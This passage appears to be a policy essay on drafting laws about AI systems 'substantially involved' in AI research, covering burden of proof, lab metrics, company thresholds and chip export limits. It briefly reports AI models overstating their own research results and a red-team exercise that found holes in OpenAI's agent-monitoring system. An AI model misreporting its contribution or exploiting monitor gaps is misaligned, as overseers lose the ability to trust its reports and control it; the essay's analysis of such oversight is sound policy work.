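The EU's chemicals law, known as REACH, requires less of companies and covers far more of them. Before it took effect in 2007, public authorities had to show that a chemical already in use was dangerous. Of about 100,000 such chemicals, they had picked out around 140 for a full assessment since 1993. Progress was slow partly because companies had little reason to produce data that might be used against them.

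REACH reversed this with a rule its text calls "no data, no market". With some exemptions, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and supply safety information, with more required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. A company that doesn't register can't legally sell the substance. By the last deadline for existing chemicals, in 2018, companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations for more than 21,000 substances, far more than under the earlier system.

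Companies submitted many files, but the quality was poor. In 2018, the European Chemicals Agency asked for more information in about three quarters of the files it checked in detail. It tended to choose files that looked weak, so the share across all files was probably lower. The law originally required the agency to check only 5 per cent of files, so a company could expect to sell for years on a poor file. The EU later raised the figure to 20 per cent. When a law makes companies supply evidence, officials still need to check it.

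The Commission predicted in 2003 that testing and registration would cost the industry €2.3 billion over 11 years. To reduce animal testing and costs, the law makes companies that sell the same substance share their test data. Small firms also pay lower fees to the agency, but they still have to buy access to data that larger competitors often control, and some dropped low-volume products instead.

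The burden is tolerable because registration only requires the company to hand over information, and the company can go on selling unless the authorities find a reason to intervene. It needs permission first only for a short list of the most dangerous substances. To get it, the company must show either that it controls the risk adequately or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. The same division would suit automated AI research. Every very large developer would file reports, and only a few listed activities would need prior approval.

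### What prosecutors must still prove

Legislatures have wide freedom to decide who must prove what when customs officers or chemicals regulators control access to a market, but less in American criminal law. Prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt, so a legislature can't make it a crime to train a model with AI "substantially involved" and then have the jury presume that involvement unless the developer disproves it.

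The limit depends heavily on drafting. In *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975), the Supreme Court struck down a Maine rule that treated an intentional, unlawful killing as murder unless the accused proved that he had acted in the heat of passion. Two years later, in *Patterson v. New York*, it upheld a very similar rule. New York defined murder as intentionally causing a death, and let the accused reduce the crime to manslaughter by proving extreme emotional disturbance. Prosecutors still had to prove everything in the definition, and the disturbance was a separate defence.

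*Smith v. United States* (2013) applied the same reasoning to a man who said he had left a drug conspiracy too long ago to be prosecuted. The Court held that he had to prove it, because leaving a conspiracy doesn't negate any element of the crime. It added that the accused knows what he did to withdraw, while the government would find it nearly impossible to prove that he did nothing. Both of these practical reasons apply closely to AI laboratories.

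A drafter could rely on *Patterson* to leave the hard question of AI involvement out of the offence. The crime might be training a model with more than 10^26 operations without a permit, with a defence for a developer that proves people made the main design decisions. Prosecutors would have to prove only the amount of computation and the lack of a permit. But the legislature would have to be willing to defend making every training run of that size without a permit a crime on its face, even if no AI helped with it. The Court also warned in *Patterson* that there are limits to redefining crimes in this way, but did not say what they are.

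### Licences and free speech

A civil law avoids that problem but may still be unconstitutional if the burden of proof deters lawful speech. California once gave military veterans a property-tax exemption only if they declared that they didn't advocate overthrowing the government, and required them to prove it if an official doubted them. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the state couldn't place this burden on them, because people who fear they can't prove their speech is lawful will keep quiet even when it is.

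Whether building an AI model counts as speech is unsettled. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how AI laws might fare in American courts, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. They advise lawmakers to assume strong protection when drafting. Scher also led the proposal for a treaty against superintelligence, so he has an interest in finding that such laws can survive, but the study also identifies where they may not.

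Under a licensing scheme, a developer needs approval to train or release a model. If the First Amendment applies, a licence restrains speech before it happens, so the law needs four safeguards: clear standards, a prompt decision, court review and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Mark and Scher expect a careful scheme to meet these requirements. The safeguards may be unnecessary if a court finds that the rules regulate only how a model is released, regardless of the content of its output.

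The fourth safeguard is hard to reconcile with the schemes used as models. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, doesn't have to show that a drug is dangerous, because the company has to show that it is safe. A statute could get around this by splitting the two burdens of proof that lawyers distinguish. The developer would have to produce the evidence, such as test results and research logs, or lose the case. The agency would then have to persuade a court that its reasons for refusing were sound, and it would lose if the records didn't support them.

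Mark and Scher also consider a law that would classify AI research as secret, as American law does for nuclear weapons design, but they are less hopeful about it. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The closest precedent is a 1979 order that stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped that case after the information came out elsewhere. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining research because of a speculative danger, even an existential one. A rule on how a company uses AI agents in its own laboratory should be easier to defend, because it doesn't stop anyone from publishing or discussing anything.

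They consider the due process risk negligible if the law says clearly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. They worry more about slowness, because an agency that follows normal American rulemaking may take longer to decide on a threshold than a laboratory takes to pass it.

### Who can prove what

The best reason to put the burden of proof on developers is that they hold the evidence, and without that burden a laboratory gains from keeping poor records. Companies may disclose much more when withholding information has consequences. Under REACH, companies that had told the authorities little for decades produced information on more than 21,000 substances in about ten years.

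However, these laws can require proof that nobody can give. SB 1047 would have required developers to rule out what a stranger might later do with a model, and the Xinjiang law requires importers to provide evidence from a place where auditors won't work. A burden of proof that nobody can meet is a ban, and a legislature that wants a ban should vote for it openly. Heavy burdens also favour companies with large legal departments. That matters less in a law aimed at a few billion-dollar laboratories, but thresholds set in 2023 are already starting to cover smaller ones.

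The successful importers used records made along the way to prove where their cotton came from, which was a fact about their own business. A laboratory could do the same for a specific claim, such as that a named engineer chose each experiment before an agent ran it. It could not prove that no AI had materially influenced a model's design, because nobody records which of a chatbot's answers changed an engineer's mind. Importers struggled most in the first months of the Xinjiang law, when officers asked for documents that their suppliers had never thought to keep. A legislature that wants laboratories to carry the burden of proof should therefore require them to keep logs well before the presumption takes effect.

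## What "substantially involved" could mean inside an AI laboratory

Suppose a legislature passes a rule for AI systems "substantially involved" in designing other AI systems, and makes laboratories keep good logs. A laboratory's lawyers would have plenty of evidence, but they wouldn't know what to look for in it. A drafter could mean at least four things by the phrase:

- work share: AI did a large part of the work of building the new system;
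- speed-up: the laboratory built it much faster than it would have without AI;
- unreviewed work: AI did a large part of the work without a person checking it;
- design contribution: AI made the choices that made the new system better than the old one.

Leading laboratories now publish figures relevant to all four readings of "substantially involved". A laboratory can be well above a threshold on one reading and below it on another.

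### One laboratory, several answers

Take an invented project that needs 100 hours of staff time. Coding takes 50 hours, and everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, takes the other 50. AI then makes coding five times faster, which cuts it to 10 hours. The project now takes 60 hours, so the total speed-up is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67.

The parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Even if coding took no time, this laboratory would be only twice as fast.

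If AI now writes the code, it does half of the project's work, measured by the hours people used to need. The laboratory therefore meets a 50 per cent work-share threshold but falls short of a twofold speed-up. A statute that used the word "substantially" without defining it would support either answer to whether AI was substantially involved.

The work share also depends on which hours the law counts. If AI is credited only with the hours it saved, its share is 40 of the original 100 hours, or 40 per cent. An inspector using current timesheets would find 10 hours of coding out of 60, or 17 per cent. A drafter who wants 50 per cent has to specify the hours the work would have taken without AI.

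The speed-up test has a different weakness. If AI also made the other half of the work 25 per cent faster, those 50 hours would fall to 40 and the total speed-up would be exactly two. Whether the law applied would then depend on a modest gain in judgement and discussion, the part of research hardest to time.

### Share of the work

Code is the easiest thing to count. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that, as of May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged (accepted) into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. Both figures may be right, but whether a law with an 85 per cent threshold covered the company could depend on which code was counted.

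The lines that Anthropic doesn't credit to Claude include files that ordinary software generates automatically. A laboratory that counted this way could easily lower the share of its code credited to AI by adding such files. If AI wrote 80,000 of 100,000 lines, adding 60,000 automatically generated lines would lower the share to 50 per cent.

Counting lines of code is also a poor way to measure progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Readers discussing an article by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, explained why. If coding used to take half of people's time, and each step forward needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, then faster coding can at most double the amount of useful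 code. An eightfold rise suggests that much of the new code is work nobody would have bothered with before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, but they probably did little to make the next model smarter.

OpenAI has counted time instead. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human labour. That would give agents 3.1/4.1, or about 76 per cent, of the total time. But six hours an agent spends retrying a broken command count the same as six hours spent finding a serious fault. A laboratory could also halve its agent-hours for the same work by running the agents on chips that are twice as fast.

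A count of finished tasks comes closer to what most people mean by work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents working on their own completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives the figure for March as 23 per cent. Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so these figures are not shares of all research. If a laboratory had 1,000 such tasks and gave its agents 400, they would complete 184 alone, or 18 per cent of the total.

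The average also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing software to serve models to users. Those rates average 68 per cent if there are four checks for every coding task, and 36 per cent if there are four coding tasks for every check. A laboratory could therefore cross a 50 per cent threshold with no change in its models.

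Reporting each kind of work separately would show differences that a single total would hide. OpenAI's September analysis used a classification from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The use of agents grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. A lawmaker worried about losing control would probably care more about the planning than the rest.

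### Speed-up

A speed-up test avoids having to decide what counts as work, but it requires estimating how fast the laboratory would have been without AI. The easiest method is to ask the staff. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

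Staff can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers thought that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when they had taken 19 per cent longer. The tools have improved a great deal since, but people are probably no better at guessing how long a job would have taken without them. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail in its questions. METR's updated review adds that the report relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see. As with the staff surveys in SB 27, employees would also have a reason to understate the speed-up if a high answer triggered restrictions.

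Outsiders can try to estimate the speed-up from the code itself. Epoch AI studied merged changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and had three AI models estimate how long one experienced engineer would have needed to reproduce each change without AI. In a small but growing fraction of cases, a contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work in a day. If the estimates are right, this is good evidence of a speed-up in programming, but it covers only one product and does not show whether OpenAI's next model arrived any sooner.

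METR has made the most thorough attempt to measure progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on training, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

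Under a law with a twofold threshold, the outcome of this case would depend on the burden of proof. With an estimate of 1.9, a regulator would probably lose narrowly if it had to show that Anthropic had more likely than not reached the threshold. Anthropic would also lose if it had to show by clear and convincing evidence that it was below the threshold.

The law would also have to specify whether it meant all acceleration or only the part that AI caused. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would then have raised it to about 1.72. The earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, is an awkward baseline because Anthropic's staff were already using AI then, so a comparison with it doesn't measure the speed-up over having no AI.

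Measured progress also depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI's index shows the best score rising in a straight line, by 14 points a year, after September 2024. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), an August paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, noted that Epoch's figures showed no recent acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that this result changes when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. If a law measured progress by released models, a company could stay below the threshold by not releasing its best ones.

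Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. That may be a fair commercial reason, but a court could not convict or fine anyone on redacted evidence. A statute with a speed-up test would need a way for judges and inspectors to see trade secrets without publishing them.

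Company statements are a poor guide to how much AI is involved in development. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt, a technology news site. The next month its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than most of the bills describe. A prosecutor enforcing a ban on recursive self-improvement could still quote him.

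### Work that nobody reviewed

Decrypt also reported that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure does not measure how much of the work people review. An engineer might tell an agent what to build, correct its plan once and never read the result, or might read every line of a change that the agent made entirely alone.

OpenAI's figures on intervention have the same limitation. Humans intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully in the six months to July. This shows that the agents often needed help, but not whether anyone checked the work they did without it.

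Anthropic describes human code review as a new bottleneck. If there were eight times as much code to review, an engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' changes would need the whole working day. Anthropic now uses an automated Claude reviewer to look for faults in proposed changes before they merge. When the company ran it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that led to incidents on its claude.ai website. This is useful, but about two thirds of those bugs would still have got through.

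A statute therefore has to say whether a check by another AI counts as review. If it does, a laboratory could report that it reviews all its work while nobody reads any of it. If the purpose is to keep people in control, only a person's review should count. Automated checks can also fail in ways that are hard to notice. Bot Mutiny also reports that in a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems.

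A laboratory could get around a "substantially involved" test by having people approve changes without reading them. Recorded reading time is some evidence of review, but an engineer can leave a window open and do something else. Inspectors could get better evidence by planting known faults in a sample of changes and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they caught only 3 out of 50, it would be hard to argue that they were really reviewing the changes. Airport security managers test screeners in much the same way, using fake weapons.

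Unreviewed work is probably the best of the four readings for a law about losing control. But it is a poor measure of pace, because a laboratory could employ thousands of diligent reviewers and still develop AI very quickly.

### Contribution to the design

A test of design contribution would depend on who came up with the changes that made the new model better, much as the federal ethics rule focuses on critical steps. Laboratories may still be some way from any threshold under this test. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

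Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated what they had found, so a law shouldn't accept an agent's own account of its contribution. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are hard to interpret. The test also covered only one problem, and models might do better on others.

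In its best example, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, and designed every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

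Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64 per cent of the time. The sample favoured the model because it included only moments when the human had chosen badly. On 127 moments when the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time.

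Suppose a law nevertheless used this reading, and a new model scored 60 on a test where the old one scored 50. Engineers could measure each change's contribution by retraining the model without it. They might find that the score drops by 6 points without a data recipe that an AI proposed, and by 7 points without an architecture that a person proposed. The two drops add up to 13 points, more than the 10-point improvement, because the changes help each other. The AI's share is either 6 out of 10 or 6 out of 13, so it is above a 50 per cent threshold on one calculation and below it on the other.

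Retraining a very large model just to assign credit would also be extremely expensive, so a laboratory would use small models instead and hope the results carried over.

This test is very easy to game. For example, an agent could suggest 20 architectures, an engineer could pick one, and the design document could name the engineer. The engineer did contribute, since choosing well among 20 ideas takes skill, but the idea was the agent's. A drafter could treat an idea as the AI's if it first appears in an AI's output, and require laboratories to keep those outputs. That rule would be over-inclusive, because an agent that proposes hundreds of ideas a day will sometimes propose one that a person would have thought of anyway.

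Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, a test based on important ideas could miss an AI responsible for most of the progress.

### The thresholds companies set for themselves

The leading companies have already had to describe some of this in their public safety frameworks, which specify the model abilities that would call for extra precautions. The table paraphrases each company's thresholds for automated research, from the versions published in 2025.

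| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI packs about two years of progress, at the average rate of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| OpenAI | AI helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by model generations arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months |
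| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially accelerated progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

These thresholds are based on whether AI can replace a worker or a team, or on how much faster progress has become, not on counts of lines of code or tasks. The invented laboratory, with its speed-up of 1.67, would not reach any of the numerical thresholds, although AI writes all of its code. A laboratory that doubled its pace would reach the numbers Anthropic and Google DeepMind used, but it would need to reach five times its original pace to meet OpenAI's.

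The duties also differ. At Anthropic's lower threshold, the company had to protect the model better against theft and explain in writing how it had addressed the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals. The higher threshold required even stronger security. OpenAI's lower threshold also required stronger security, but at the higher one the company committed to stop further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind matched each threshold to a recommended level of security. In September 2025 it added that its reviewers should examine a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before the company uses such models internally on a large scale.

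For a legislature, the weakness of these frameworks is that each company decides whether it has reached its own threshold. In August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in its risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet think it was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports METR's finding that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and added that it had plausibly exceeded twofold overall. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. The public statement was therefore defensible, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to doubling its research speed.

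ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

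In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects a laboratory to change or otherwise ignore a threshold if its model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way. He also expects the laboratory to act cautiously with a model that is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed the threshold. A company that behaved like that might be making sensible decisions, but its thresholds wouldn't bind it. A statutory threshold would bind it, which is a good reason to have one and to choose the number more carefully.

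A law that restricts research with a single model once it crosses a threshold may mostly move the research to other models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power given to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 per cent. The amount given to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. OpenAI describes this as consistent with substitution, though one week is a short period.

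### What laboratories could report

Fist and colleagues would start by getting better information. They want AI companies to publish regular figures on their use of AI in research, and several of these fit the four readings:

- the number of human research staff and the amount of AI they use, over time;
- the size and difficulty of the tasks that staff delegate to AI, and how often people review or intervene in each type;
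- how quickly the company's models are improving, and what is driving the improvement;
- the computing power spent on experiments that AI designed, compared with experiments that people designed.

The comparison of experiments is the most original measure. It gives more weight to large experiments than to small ones, and a laboratory already knows how much computing power each one uses. But the laboratory would need a published rule for deciding who designed an experiment in mixed cases, such as when an agent proposed it and an engineer changed two settings.

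They don't want the law to require these figures. They think mandates for public disclosure should focus on how companies manage risks, and that employees and industry bodies should press for the rest. METR's assessment of Anthropic three months later suggests that commercial worries about disclosure are less manageable than they think, because Anthropic let METR see a remarkable amount but then redacted most of what mattered. OpenAI, which would have to comply, wrote in September that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Since a regulated company is asking for a stricter rule than the think tank is, it is probably reasonable for a legislature to require at least a confidential report.

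Fist and colleagues support another bill with wording close to the candidate phrase. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that have shown, "when unprompted", the ability to "materially accelerate or automate" the research, development or improvement of advanced AI. "Materially accelerate" is a speed-up test and "automate" is closer to work share, so the bill combines two of the readings and gives no number for either. "Unprompted" is a bigger problem, because researchers normally give an agent an instruction before it does anything. A company could therefore argue that its agents have never shown this ability unprompted, even if they do most of its research. If the drafters meant that nobody had set out to test for the ability, they should define "unprompted" that way in the bill.

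### Five borderline cases

Most disputes would concern ordinary practices that people don't think of as an AI designing an AI. The table applies the four readings to four such practices at a hypothetical leading laboratory that is building its next large model.

| Practice | Work share | Speed-up | Unreviewed work | Design contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | High, by lines | Small | Low | Low |
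| Synthetic training data | Very high, if data counts as work | Probably large | Very high | Depends on who chose the recipe |
| AI graders | High, by number of judgements | Probably large | High | Partly the AI's |
| An agent proposes an architecture | Tiny | Unknown until someone tests it | Low | High |

In code completion, an AI assistant finishes the line an engineer is typing. The engineer sees every suggestion and already knows roughly what the line should be. A law that covered code completion would cover practically all modern programming, and the assistant's involvement looks substantial only when measured by lines of code. A drafter can exclude code completion by name with little downside.

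Synthetic training data is text that one model generates to train another. No laboratory could have people read it all. At 250 words a minute, a person reads roughly 20,000 tokens an hour, so reading a trillion tokens would take about 25,000 people a year of full-time work. The data may affect the new model more than any line of code does, since the model learns its behavior from it. Whether an AI "designed" the new model depends on who made the decisions about the data. If engineers wrote the instructions for generating it and tested samples, the AI was more like a tool. If agents decided what the data should teach and changed the recipe as results came in, they were designing the model in any ordinary sense of the word.

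AI graders are harder to classify. In much of today's training, a model answers a question, another model scores the answer, and training adjusts the first model to earn higher scores. The people who wrote the scoring guide made the main design choice. But the grader applies the guide millions of times, including to cases its writers never imagined, and the new model learns from those judgements. A sensible rule might depend on whether people wrote the guide and regularly compared the grader's scores with their own. If an AI wrote the guide as well as grading the answers, there is a strong case for calling that AI a designer.

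An agent that proposes an architecture is the clearest case of design, even if the proposal took ten minutes and engineers did everything else. The other three readings would probably not cover it. If the architecture turns out to be no better than the old one, though, it is odd to say that the AI was substantially involved in improving anything. A drafter who uses the design reading has to decide whether the law applies when the agent proposes the architecture, when the laboratory adopts it or when the results come in. Adoption is the best choice because it leaves a record and comes before the training run.

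The last case is an outside customer, such as a small company that uses a laboratory's public model to write the training code for its own AI system. The laboratory may never find out. If the law put duties on the laboratory, the laboratory would have to watch every customer's work, which would be intrusive and probably ineffective. The duty should fall on whoever develops the new system, with the usual size limits to protect small firms. The laboratory should be responsible only if it knows about the project and shares in the results. This rule would also cover the friendly startup in the SB 27 example.

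### A threshold that every leading laboratory has passed

Any low threshold based on the share of work done by AI would now cover every leading American laboratory whose figures are public. Claude writes more than four fifths of Anthropic's merged code, AI writes most of Google's production code, and OpenAI's research organisation uses more agent time than human time. A test of whether AI played a "material" or "significant" part would not distinguish between these laboratories, now or in the future.

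Whether universal coverage is a flaw depends on the duties the law imposes, as with Colorado's low threshold. If the law requires reports, universal coverage is the aim, because the regulator wants to compare companies and see trends. For reporting, Fist and colleagues define automated AI research as any use of AI to accelerate AI research, so no leading developer could claim to fall outside the definition.

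If the law requires a permit or bans the activity, a low threshold is a flaw because it would make every leading laboratory apply for permission or stop, whatever it was doing. That amounts to regulating frontier AI development as a whole. A legislature that wants to do that should define the developers by spending or computing power and leave out AI's involvement, because a test that every leading laboratory meets would only add lawsuits about what "substantially" means.

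Waiting for a high threshold risks acting too late, because the evidence takes time to arrive. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models from mid-July, just over 16 weeks earlier, had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, and METR had far better access than most regulators could expect. In that time, a laboratory improving its models at twice the old rate would have made progress that used to take more than seven months. A legislature that wants to step in at a twofold speed-up should therefore set the trigger lower. One and a half times might be reasonable, but on METR's main estimate Anthropic has probably passed that already.

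## Chips: export limits by exact number, and AI in chip design

Since October 2022, US officials have used performance figures to decide which AI chips companies may sell to China. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, has repeatedly designed products that fall just below the limits, so there are now four years of evidence on how companies respond to exact limits. A law on AI that helps design chips would be harder to write, because it would have to measure the AI's part in the work as well as the chip. Manufacturers publish a chip's performance, but nobody can look up how much an AI contributed to a research project.

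### Two limits joined by "and"

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It required a licence to send a chip to China if the chip could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and score at least 4,800 for computing performance.

An exporter calculates the score by multiplying how many trillion operations the chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its main connection to other chips ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The limits fit the A100 so closely that officials had presumably based them on it. Officials reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial, so the rule was close to a ban.

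Because a chip had to meet both conditions to be restricted, Nvidia needed to change only one figure. In November 2022 it announced the A800, which had the A100's computing performance but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It then made the same change to the A100's successor, the H100, to produce the H800. The H800 scored about 15,840, more than three times the performance limit, but Nvidia could still sell it in China without a licence.

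The transfer rate was a reasonable thing to measure because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so slow connections waste time. But fast connections turned out not to be essential for training an advanced model. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s, using software that hid much of the delay.

### The 2023 limits and the H20

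The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covered any data-centre chip that scored 4,800 or more. It also dropped the transfer rate as a criterion, according to the National Law Review.

With only that limit, a buyer could have bought more, smaller chips and connected them. The bureau therefore added "performance density", which is roughly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip that scores 1,600 or more is also covered if its density is at least 5.92. Suppose a designer splits a chip with a score of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres into three equal chips. Each scores 1,600 and still has a density of 6, so the rule covers all three. The rule would not cover four chips that score 1,500 each, whatever their density, although together they score 6,000. The buyer would, however, have to pay for extra connections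 and accept the delays they cause.

The bureau also put lighter controls on weaker data-centre chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, so it fell just below the score threshold in the first test and the density threshold in the second.

| Chip | Computing score | Data exchange, gigabytes per second | Covered by the 2022 limits? | Covered by the 2023 limits? |
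|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,840 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,840 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

The A800 and the H20 both avoided the export limits, but the A800 kept all of the A100's computing performance, while the H20 gave up 85 per cent of the H100's. If a limit tracks the danger, it has worked when a company redesigns a product to meet it. By the same standard, a laboratory that relabels its research as safety work is doing what Nvidia did with the A800, while one that keeps its newest model out of research for three months has given something up, as Nvidia did with the H20.

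The 2023 rule also corrected some drafting faults. Companies had complained that there were several ways to calculate the performance score, so the bureau set out clearer criteria for a single measure. California's SB 27 would let each developer choose its own measure. Exporters had also struggled with a clause covering anything "elsewhere" on the control list that met the same performance limits, so the bureau replaced it with nine named entries. But it refused to give companies much longer to prepare, because six months' notice in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. A law that announced a future limit on training runs would give laboratories a similar reason to rush runs through before the limit took effect.

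One part of the 2023 rule still depends on how a company describes its product. A chip that scores less than 4,800 is exempt if the company neither designs nor markets it for data centres. Two chips with identical performance could therefore have different legal status if one is marketed for data centres and the other for gaming.

### From the H20 to the H200

The H20 is good at running a trained model because it can move data to and from its own memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, compared with 3,350 for the H100. The export limits did not measure this speed. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the published limits had not changed. Nvidia wrote off about $4.5 billion, and that summer the government agreed to grant licences. An official letter can close a gap much faster than a new rule, but other companies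 can't read it to learn how the rules apply to them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) went further in January. Officials now review applications to export a chip to China case by case if it scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so officials seem to have drawn this limit around a product too. Exporters still need a licence for these chips, and the thresholds affect only how sceptically officials treat the application.

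Two conditions make this limit harder to exploit than the earlier limits. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, so a company can't design a new one to score 20,999. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment. A drafter could copy the date condition by exempting only AI tools that were already on sale when the law passed. That exemption would leave out some harmless new tools, so the law would need a way to add them.

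The exporter also has to certify that sales won't delay American orders and that shipments to China won't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. These conditions concern American supply more than the chip's danger.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive, did not explain why, so the halt is only weak evidence about whether the January limits were well chosen.

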